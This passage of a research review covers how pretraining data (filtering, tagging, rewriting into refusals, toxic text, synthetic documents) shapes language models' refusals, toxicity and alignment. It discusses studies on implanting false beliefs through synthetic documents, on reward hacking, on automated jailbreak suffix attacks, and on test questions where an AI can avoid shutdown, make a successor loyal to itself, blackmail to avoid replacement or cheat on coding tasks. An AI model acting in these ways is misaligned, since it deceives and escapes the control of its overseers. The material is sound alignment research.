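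The role named in the prompt also matters. The researchers marked the reply as coming from an assistant, and a language model may predict more scrupulous replies from an assistant than from, say, a henchman. Pythia refused 13% of requests when the prompt only marked who was speaking, and all of them when the prompt also described an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The description doesn't mention harm. The result fits the view that a model predicts an assistant will reply as a conscientious person would, but in many of these refusals Pythia also claimed to be unable to comply.

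People often write things like "Sorry, I can't help with that" online because they don't know the answer. A base model trained on many such replies may produce them without any norm against harm. This alone wouldn't explain why Llama 3.1 refused harmful requests 20 times as often as harmless ones. But writing malware is also harder than suggesting a recipe, so a model that says "I don't know how" in response to difficult requests could appear to be avoiding harm. Adding difficult but harmless requests to the test would help show whether the refusals depend on difficulty or harmfulness.

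These explanations can all be partly right. For LLaMA 1 and Pythia, the most plausible are the assistant role and common phrases, both of which depend on ordinary human writing. Newer models have the same influences plus transcripts, filtering and instruction data. Developers rarely publish enough about a corpus for outsiders to tell how much each contributes.

### Assistants trained on old text

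Models trained only on historical text offer a cleaner test, because their corpora contain almost no writing about chatbots. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Some later text slipped through, and the model knows a little about the United Nations. The team also trained a twin on FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists the twin among the released models, for use in controlled comparisons.

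Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie for conversation on requests and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated talkie's replies for how well they followed instructions, and further training favored the highly rated ones. In the last round, they trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that AI feedback gave talkie some modern habits. If the chat version refuses a dangerous request, it may have learned to do so from Claude.

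Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. For fine-tuning, they accepted an answer only if its words came from a historical source passage or a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A modern assistant could help write the questions, but this rule made it unlikely that a chatbot's refusals would enter the answers. They fine-tuned one version on just 1,000 examples, so its behavior should still depend heavily on pretraining.

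These models were built mainly to study history, forecasting and generalization. Levine and colleagues give no refusal rates for talkie, and Luo and colleagues evaluated TypewriterLM on language understanding and on whether its knowledge stops at 1913. The obvious next step is to give the same harmful requests to talkie's base version and its modern twin, with the same neutral prompt. If talkie refused about as often as the twin, writing from before 1931 would be enough to produce refusals, though someone would still have to check whether those refusals mentioned the harm or only a lack of knowledge.

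A large gap would be harder to interpret because the modern web differs from old books in many ways besides containing chatbot transcripts, and scanning errors make the old text harder to learn from. Researchers could isolate the effect of the transcripts by training one model on FineWeb snapshots from before 2023 and another on later snapshots, with matched topics and sources.

### Rare and recent in 2026

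Assistant transcripts and refusals were probably rare in the pretraining text of the models used in the original weak-to-strong experiments, since most of that text was older than ChatGPT. A model trained in 2026 can draw on almost four years of assistant-written text, including articles about chatbots that misbehave. Some developers also add refusals on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines.

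Even so, refusals are probably still a tiny share of ordinary web text. With the illustrative figure of 38,000 refusals per snapshot, and assumed lengths of 50 tokens per refusal and 500 per page, refusals would account for about one token in 420,000, compared with the one in 200 assumed earlier for sentiment.

A model may learn what a refusal looks like from web text, but it also has to learn which requests to decline. To learn this, it needs examples of refusals with the requests that prompted them, and of similar requests that an assistant rightly answers. Chat logs and instruction data contain such examples, but stray refusals on web pages mostly appear without the request. How rare assistant norms are in the pretraining data of a 2026 model therefore depends more on what its developers added than on the web, and two base models released in the same month could differ greatly. If the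 hypothesis is right, weak labels should elicit harmlessness more fully from the model whose corpus contains more of these examples.

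## Filtering, rewriting and tagging harmful text during pretraining

Developers who collect web text for pretraining can change it before a model sees it. Suppose a crawl picks up a forum post explaining how to break into an ex-partner's phone. A developer could do any of the following:

- Filtering deletes the post. The corpus then has one less example of harm, but it may also lose the angry replies on the same page.
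- Rewriting replaces the post with, say, an article about stalking and what it does to victims. This adds disapproval.
- A refusal dialogue replaces it with a conversation in which one person asks for the instructions and the other declines. This adds the speech act, along with the kind of request that should prompt it.
- Tagging keeps the post and inserts a marker for unsafe text. The angry replies were already an implicit label, and the marker makes that label explicit.

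If the hypothesis is right, filtering should weaken a model's concept of harmfulness, and the other three changes should strengthen it.

### Conditional pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested tagging on small models, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. Their method, conditional pretraining, works as follows for toxicity:

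1. Split each document into sentences and have a classifier score how toxic each one is.
2. Put a "good" marker before every sentence that scores well enough and a "bad" marker before the rest.
3. Pretrain on the marked text by ordinary next-token prediction.
4. To generate text, start with the "good" marker and let the model continue.

Without markers, a model that can't tell whether the next sentence will be good or bad has to average over both, as in the earlier example of legal and tennis pages. Suppose 5% of sentences are bad, and a certain insult has a probability of 2% in bad sentences and 0.01% in good ones. The average is about 0.11%. With the "good" marker in front, the probability falls to 0.01%, less than a tenth as much. The model still learns from the bad sentences, which it couldn't do if a filter had removed them.

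Korbak and colleagues compared tagging, or conditional pretraining, with ordinary pretraining and four alternatives. One was filtering, another lowered the probability of each word in a bad sentence, and two methods borrowed from reinforcement learning gave more weight to text with better scores. Across 4,096 generated samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after tagging. Tagging also preserved general language ability. Filtering also performed well, but on the study's two other tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy Python code, it reduced general ability more than any other method.

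The tagged models also better resisted prompts that another language model wrote to draw out toxic text or personal information. After ten rounds of these attacks, they scored up to ten times better than the ordinary models, though all the models' scores were still getting worse in the tenth round. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that models trained by penalizing the words in bad sentences resisted the attacks even better on toxicity. It also mentions later work that got good results by tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data.

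Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models in the ordinary way on the first 50% or 90% of the data and used tags only for the rest. These models scored worse than those trained with tags throughout, and the later the tags began, the worse they scored. The team concluded that it is better to learn good behavior from the start than to learn bad behavior and then try to unlearn it. But models that started late also saw fewer tags, so the result could be due to the amount of tagged text, its timing, or both.

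### Rewriting the harmful part of a corpus

*Safety Pretraining*, the 2025 study that turned harmful web pages into refusals, combined all four changes in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers, a language model with 7 billion parameters and a small fine-tuned one, scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counted. Using the higher score flags some harmless pages but misses fewer harmful ones. The score determined how each page was treated.

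Another language model took pages with scores of 1 to 3 and rewrote each in one of twelve styles, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. The rewritten text had to keep the facts, explain why the subject was sensitive, and remain safe even if someone read a single sentence out of context. One original was little more than a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that it shows something very hurtful and connects it to racism. The resulting collection, SafeWeb, has about 100 billion tokens.

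RefuseWeb is a collection of dialogues made from pages with scores of 4 or 5. In each dialogue, a user makes a harmful request, and an assistant politely declines, explains the harm and sometimes suggests an alternative. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher, so the refusals don't all come from an AI. Another collection, Moral Education, contains articles with moral lessons that a language model wrote from these dialogues.

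The researchers also inserted a marker for potentially unsafe content at a random 5% of token positions in harmful passages, and never in safe text. To predict the marker, the model has to distinguish harmful passages from safe ones. If we assume for scale that 1% of the corpus is unsafe, about one token in 2,000 would be a marker. That is 5,000 times the frequency assumed earlier for the wording of refusals, one token in 10 million. Tagging can therefore make a rare concept more useful for predicting the training text without adding new examples of it.

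The markers can also be used to filter text during generation. The model keeps several possible continuations and estimates, for each, how likely the next token is to be the marker. It drops the half with the highest estimates and chooses the most probable of the rest. No labeling is needed at this stage, because the model already predicts the marker as part of the text.

### What reduced harmful answers

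The study's main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. For base models, the researchers rewrote the requests as the beginnings of harmful texts and counted how often the model continued them. They then gave all the models the same kind of post-training, which included refusals, and finally fine-tuned them on grade-school math problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data is known to weaken refusals.

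| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining and marker-avoiding generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After math fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

*Safety Pretraining* is best known for reducing attack success from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% in its chart), as shown in the last row. Nearly half of that fall is due to the way the model generates text. With ordinary generation, the changes to the corpus reduced attack success only to 23.0%. The middle row matters for comparing corpora because post-training made all the models look nearly perfect, and the effect of the pretraining text became visible again only after the math fine-tuning.

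The researchers added the changes one at a time and measured attack success after math fine-tuning. Training only on pages with a score of 0 raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6%, and the refusal dialogues lowered it further to 25.1%. The moral articles then lowered it to 23.0% according to the chart, or 20.0% according to the text. On either figure, the moral articles made less difference than the rewritten pages or the refusal dialogues, although the researchers describe the articles as bringing the largest gain. Each result also depends on what was already in the corpus. The articles cover the same harmful requests as the refusal dialogues, so they might have helped more if the researchers had added them before the dialogues.

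The hypothesis predicts the rise from filtering, since a corpus with only safe pages has very little contrast to learn from. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The refusal result fits the earlier suggestion that text has to connect dangerous requests with refusals.

Tags worked much better when they were present from the start of training. After math fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model that had seen tags in pretraining and about 30% of the time against one that had seen them only in fine-tuning. Marking 5% of positions worked better than marking 3% or 10%.

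To check whether these gains came simply from refusing more often, the researchers gave the models 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. The safety-pretrained model gave more helpful answers than the ordinary one and did not appear to refuse more often, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8% with the original corpus and 42.9% with the full set of changes.

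### When the changes begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same collections and model size but varied when the new text first appeared. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the rewritten pages, refusals and moral articles from the start. Two others trained only on safe text at first, one for the first 20% of tokens and the other for the first 60%. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout. The researchers ran the comparison both with and without tags.

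The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary generation, which supports the earlier result on filtering. The safest base models started receiving the new text after 20% or 60% of training. After math fine-tuning, starting at about 20% worked best. With marker-avoiding generation, starting at the beginning of training usually worked best, which gives the model the most practice at predicting the marker.

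An exception was an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. With marker-avoiding generation, models that started receiving the new text 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining resisted this attack much better than those that received it from the beginning or never did. With ordinary generation, timing made no clear difference.

Sam and colleagues also used linear probes to measure how well each model's activations separated harmful web text from safe text. Starting earlier improved the separation slightly without tags and more with tags. The model that had tags from the beginning had the highest AUC. The paper plots AUC only as curves, without listing values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

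Some of this improvement is almost guaranteed for the tagged models. A language model calculates the score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of its final activations. If it has learned to predict the marker after harmful text, the marker's weights already work as a linear probe for harmfulness. The slight improvement without tags is therefore better evidence that exposure to rewritten harmful text and refusals makes harmfulness easier to detect with a linear probe.

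Pretraining that makes harmfulness easiest for a probe to detect doesn't necessarily make a model least likely to do harm. Probes separated harmful from harmless text best when the interventions started at 0% of pretraining, but the base models that were safest under ordinary generation had a later start. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only shallow rules about safety if it hasn't yet learned much about language and the world, but they haven't tested this explanation.

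The models that started earlier also saw more of the new text in total. Sam and colleagues point out that seeing more of it didn't consistently make models safer, so amount alone can't explain the pattern. They also found that leaving pages out lowered accuracy on a trivia benchmark. Accuracy was 12.7% with a start at 0% and 6.0% with safe text only, which suggests that the harmful pages contain many ordinary facts that survive rewriting.

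### Filtering dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for filtering concerns dangerous facts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release a model that anyone could download and modify but that would be of little use for making biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about risky biology.

Their filter first searched for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on such subjects. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

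The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about risky biology when they couldn't compare the possible answers, and showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The effect of filtering also lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added in post-training could withstand.

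But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts, but it hadn't stopped the models from understanding a biology abstract or made them reluctant to answer.

### Toxic text as training material

Results for toxicity suggest the opposite. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, an early large study, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. Removing toxic documents made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at other tasks. Removing the least toxic documents improved performance on some tasks. Of the sources they examined, books were the most toxic and among the best written. Much of the writing about cruelty and its consequences appears in novels, so a filter for toxic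 language could remove many of the implicit labels that teach a model to disapprove of cruelty.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text, depending on the model.

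Their reasoning starts from the limited room inside a network. A model has far more concepts than dimensions in which to represent them, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the direction for toxicity were close to the one for, say, informal writing, suppressing one would also suppress the other.

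The researchers first tested this in a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell sharply toward the common patterns' level of about 0.8 as more examples were added. This directly tests the second premise, that frequency makes a concept salient, if salience includes how distinct a concept is from its neighbors. However, the patterns were artificial sequences and nothing like a moral concept.

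In the language models, Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to detect toxic statements. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) when 25% of the pretraining text came from 4chan than when none did. This average gain was small, but the model trained with 4chan posts also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate. Those heads matter most for steering, which changes the activations of selected heads to make the output less toxic.

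The table compares a model trained on clean text with one trained on 10% toxic text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The prompts come from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about 13 demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
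| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

As expected, toxic text made the base model more toxic. But after every treatment, the model pretrained on toxic text was less toxic than the clean model. Strong steering damaged its general language ability more than the clean model's, so the strong-steering row exaggerates its advantage. With weak steering, though, it was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and predicted ordinary text better than that model did.

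Of these experiments, the one in the last row comes closest to testing the whole hypothesis. It used DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Both models were trained on the same pairs, taken from a general collection of AI-rated answers, and differed only in their pretraining text. Preference training lowered the toxicity score by 2.5 points in the clean model and by 22 points in the model that had seen more toxic text.

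Other explanations are possible. The model trained with 4chan posts started out more toxic, so its toxicity could fall further, although that can't explain why it ended up less toxic than the clean model. It also trained on slightly more text in total, because the researchers added the posts to a fixed amount of clean text. And 4chan has its own slang and subjects, so the model may have learned to recognize that particular forum as well as toxicity in general.

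Steering worked best with 10% toxic text in the pretraining data, and preference training with 10% to 15%. Above those shares, toxicity rose again. Li and colleagues warn that the best share will differ for other models. They also tried the automated character-string attack on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained with toxic text, a difference that could be due to chance.

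### Removing a fact and teaching a distinction

O'Brien et al. and Li et al. can both be right because their goals for the pretraining data differed. A biological weapons protocol is a set of precise facts found in a small share of documents. If those documents are missing, the model can't work out the protocol from the rest of its training data, and later training on other subjects won't make the model produce it. Toxicity is a distinction between kinds of text. A model can write an insult without specialist knowledge, so removing toxic examples leaves it able to write insults but gives it less data for learning to tell toxic text from other text.

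O'Brien and colleagues propose much the same division, between knowledge and propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested variants of a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* and found that these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They present the division as a guess that fits the results so far. It also explains why filtering worked in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, which measured how toxic a model's text was straight after pretraining. At that point, a model that has seen fewer insults writes fewer of them. The model is also worse at distinguishing toxic text from other text, but this matters only when someone tries to steer it or train it further.

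Many safety traits depend on both what a model knows and what it doesn't know. To decline a request for help with a pathogen, a model has to recognize that the request is dangerous, and it helps if the model also doesn't know the answer. A developer could remove the protocols and keep the news reports, histories and arguments about biological weapons. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* might remove some of the documents the developer wants to keep, since it flagged documents by their vocabulary.

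A student that hardly distinguishes toxic text from rude or informal text would have trouble working out which one a faulty supervisor's labels refer to. Filtering should therefore make harmlessness harder to elicit with weak labels, even if it makes the base model milder.

### From a small safe model to a larger one

Pretraining a new model for every change to the corpus is expensive. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues tried to transfer the effects of safety pretraining to models that had never had it. They used the 1.7-billion-parameter base model from *Safety Pretraining* as the teacher and ordinary models of the same size or larger as students.

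The student writes a response to a prompt from SafeWeb, RefuseWeb or Moral Education. At each step, the teacher calculates probabilities for the next token given what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. A second term in the objective trains the student on ordinary instruction data so that it keeps its other abilities. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on math problems and measured attack success, averaged over four sets of harmful requests.

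| Student | Ordinary safety post-training | With the safety-pretrained teacher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 16.7% | 11.9% |

The result depended on the teacher's safety pretraining. When the smallest student learned in the same way from a teacher that had only had safety post-training, its attack success rate after the math fine-tuning was 15.8%. The result also depended on the student writing the responses. When it trained on text written by the safety-pretrained teacher instead, the rate was 15.5%. Shang and colleagues think this is because the teacher's text rarely contains the kinds of mistakes the student makes, so the student never sees them corrected.

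When at least 20% of the later fine-tuning examples were harmful, the smallest student was no safer than one with ordinary post-training, but the teacher remained much safer than both. A similar experiment used a *Deep Ignorance* model as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter model that already knew the risky biology as the student. After math fine-tuning, the student's accuracy on biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. The accuracy of a student treated instead with a standard method for removing knowledge after pretraining rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

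This setup resembles weak-to-strong training because the teacher is much less capable than its students. It averaged 27.4% on four general benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for the smallest student after training. But the teacher was safer, with a lower attack success rate after math fine-tuning (0.8%) than any of the students. The students also trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which contain much more information than a label that may be wrong.

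None of these studies measured how much of a performance gap weak labels recover. Shang and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues, but had no faulty labels for a safety trait and no ceiling model trained on correct ones. Li and colleagues changed the corpus and kept the preference data the same, but measured the toxicity of the models' output, not how accurately a student judged toxicity after learning from an often mistaken supervisor.

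## Synthetic documents that teach norms and beliefs before supervision

Filtering, rewriting and tagging all start from pages that a crawl has already collected. If few pages express a norm, a developer can instead have a language model write thousands of articles, stories and reports about it, then train a model on them as if they came from the web. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, lets researchers choose how often a concept appears in the training text, so they can check whether more frequent concepts are easier to elicit later.

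Much of the careful measurement concerns facts, because it is easier to check whether a model has learned a fact than a norm.

### From a belief to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the basic procedure. Suppose researchers want a model to answer as if cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F:

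1. They write a detailed description of a world in which the belief is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model summarizes the description as a list of key facts and suggests types of document that might mention each one, such as a textbook or a news article.
3. It turns each type into ideas for specific documents and writes several versions of each.
4. It criticizes and revises each document to make it more realistic and consistent.
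5. The researchers train the target model on the documents with the ordinary next-token loss.
6. They test whether the model uses the belief in new contexts.

Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents. At first, the revision step seemed to strengthen the belief greatly. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the description, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

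Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that models trained this way tended to bring up the new belief in answers to unrelated questions. To prevent this, they mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put the same short marker at the start of every synthetic document, without training the model to predict it. They also compared the documents with paraphrases of the original description and found that variety was a major reason models applied the belief in new contexts. This matters for measuring prevalence, because 40,000 paraphrases and 40,000 different documents would give similar counts.

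Models seem to learn information better from documents than from chat transcripts with the same content. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this with documents about the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave. They turned each document into a chat where a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less than models trained on the chats. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning from documents, while chats might teach a model that the assistant invents answers on the subject.

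### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it acts consistently with that claim in many contexts. They implanted false facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models. Some misstated the outcome of a recent news event, while others contradicted basic science. One set of documents stated that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

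Two tests used multiple-choice questions and a third used open-ended ones. In the hardest test, the model saw descriptions of both the true and the false version and had to reason about which was more likely. Scores on this test fell steadily as the facts became less plausible. After training on the gravity documents, Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but it recognized the real law when it saw both descriptions.

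Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct using synthetic documents, a persuasive instruction in the prompt, or direct edits to the model's weights. To test whether a model applied its new belief about cakes, they had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Documents and prompts both worked well on tasks like these, except with the least plausible facts, while editing the weights mostly failed.

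Prompts were much less effective than documents once the researchers challenged the models. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had another model argue with it for four turns. Models that had only read a persuasive prompt often gave up the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept it, though again not when the claim was among the least plausible. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

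The researchers also trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. The probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, both for models trained on documents and for models given a persuasive prompt. A probe can therefore find that a model represents a claim as true even when the model would drop it after one challenge, which is another reason not to rely on probes alone to measure salience.

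In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using some of the implanted facts as examples, and tested the probes on a subject left out of that training. The probes classified most of the false facts as false, but they missed all of the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. Synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than web pages do, so the probes may have partly detected the documents' style.

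These experiments covered isolated facts, and Slocum and colleagues caution that results may differ for norms and larger systems of belief. A norm for AI assistants may be easier to implant than a false law of physics, because much less ordinary text contradicts it. But many stories show AI behaving badly, and they could weaken the effect of documents about a well-behaved assistant.

### Pretraining on text about AI

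If models learn from such stories how an AI is supposed to act, they may act that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Hu, Wright and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded. Training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to do this, without giving examples, could make a model do it more or less often.

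Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a further stage of next-token training on selected text. They compared four corpora:

- The unfiltered corpus contained the usual amount of writing about AI.
- The filtered corpus left out text that matched a list of terms about AI and hostile nonhuman minds, such as HAL 9000. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated pages from the rest took its place.
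- The misalignment corpus added synthetic documents about AIs that act badly to the unfiltered text.
- The alignment corpus added documents about AIs that act well in similar situations.

The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens. If knowing how the AI will behave helps predict one in every 200 tokens in these documents, it helps predict one in every 20,000 tokens overall, which is 500 times the frequency assumed earlier for the wording of refusals.

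To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad option is always useful to an AI with its own aims, for example because it avoids a shutdown. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI behaves well and as many in which it behaves badly. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

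The table gives the share of misaligned choices by the base models.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the better test, because training on thousands of documents about one situation is close to training on the answer. Alignment documents worked as well on the textbook questions as on the others. Misalignment documents had no effect on the textbook questions and only a small effect on the others.

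Scores of 45% and 51% are close to chance, so those models may have lacked a clear prediction of what an AI would do, rather than predicting that it would misbehave. The filtered model was trained on very little writing about AI, yet it chose the good action on 78% of the textbook questions. It may have generalized from ordinary writing about decent conduct, as expected from the abundance argument. Stories about AI may have interfered with this in the unfiltered model.

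The alignment documents often include the bad option and the AI's reasons for rejecting it. *Negation Neglect* discusses models that fail to learn negations in their training text. Such a model might learn to deceive from a story in which an AI decides not to deceive anyone, but the 6% result suggests that this didn't happen here. Tice and colleagues think the rejected options may even have helped, since the filtered model had almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice.

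### What lasted through post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained with alignment documents chose badly on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the misalignment documents no longer did any harm, since the model pretrained with them now also chose badly less often than the unfiltered model.

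The post-training data included about 176,000 safety examples, but these mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking by the AI. Examples that addressed those behaviors might have narrowed the gap between the models. Without them, post-training slightly raised the rate of bad choices in the model that had started out best.

The documents also worked when the team added them late. Some models received about 500 million tokens of them only in midtraining, and others received them only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Both approaches used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the main experiment but changed the base models' choices more. After post-training, models trained with alignment documents from the start still did best, making misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the final-stage version.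 Late misalignment documents, unlike early ones, could leave a model worse after post-training. The documents' effect therefore depends on when they appear in training as well as on their prevalence.

The alignment documents lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not protect the models from emergent misalignment after narrow training on harmful answers. The team trained each model only once, and the models were too small for realistic tests with tools.

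### OpenAI's replication

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a much stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. After pretraining, one version was trained on 230,000 alignment documents, about 340 million tokens. Another was trained on the same number of misalignment documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

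On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the alignment version did best of the three and the misalignment version did worst, as expected. All three made far fewer bad choices than the models in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

This order did not hold consistently in other tests. OpenAI ran seven chat evaluations, including one for deception based on real ChatGPT conversations and one that tests whether a model will blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The alignment and misalignment versions had similar scores on five. The alignment version did better on blackmail, and the misalignment version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model worked as an agent, such as coding problems that it could only pass by cheating, all three versions had about the same average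 score.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Tice and colleagues tested only choices between two described actions, and OpenAI also found an effect on those. OpenAI's models also went through much more other training after the documents. The OpenAI team notes that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that documents added earlier might have a more lasting effect.

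### Both kinds of document may make alignment salient

One of OpenAI's results is more relevant to the hypothesis than the negative findings. Both versions trained on documents scored at least as well as the version trained without them on every chat evaluation, and substantially better on two. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment more salient, however the AI in them behaved. Reinforcement learning might then need fewer examples to teach good behavior.

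Stories about a deceptive AI and stories about an honest one both teach a model the distinction between honesty and deception, much as good and bad reviews both teach it about sentiment. If frequency makes a concept salient, either set of stories should help a student model recognize what a supervisor's labels refer to, but only the stories about an honest AI should directly make the model more honest. Researchers who measure behavior right after training on the documents could therefore conclude that documents about misaligned AI are harmful or useless, even if those documents would make later supervision more effective.

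This explanation fits a result from Tice and colleagues, in which the model that initially made the most misaligned choices later made fewer than the unfiltered model. It also fits the earlier experiment in which preference training reduced toxicity much more after pretraining on 4chan posts.

OpenAI's result could have other causes. The version without documents had no extra training in their place, so any 340 million tokens of synthetic text might have helped. A comparison with documents on an unrelated subject would have tested this. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents might also have taught the models to recognize alignment tests and behave better during them. Nobody measured salience directly, for instance by checking whether the models now used alignment to explain examples that fit several rules.

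### A specification that settles ambiguous examples

An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that check. The researchers first trained base models on synthetic documents about a model specification, which is a developer's description of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on example conversations. In this experiment, the assistant in those conversations preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie.

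These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for particular cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations. The affordability model then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The other model gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture.

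Both values fit every example equally well, so in the earlier Bayesian model the examples leave the prior odds between them unchanged. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the documents must have changed those odds. The documents alone had less effect than the documents followed by the cheese conversations, so the conversations must have added to whatever preference the documents had instilled.

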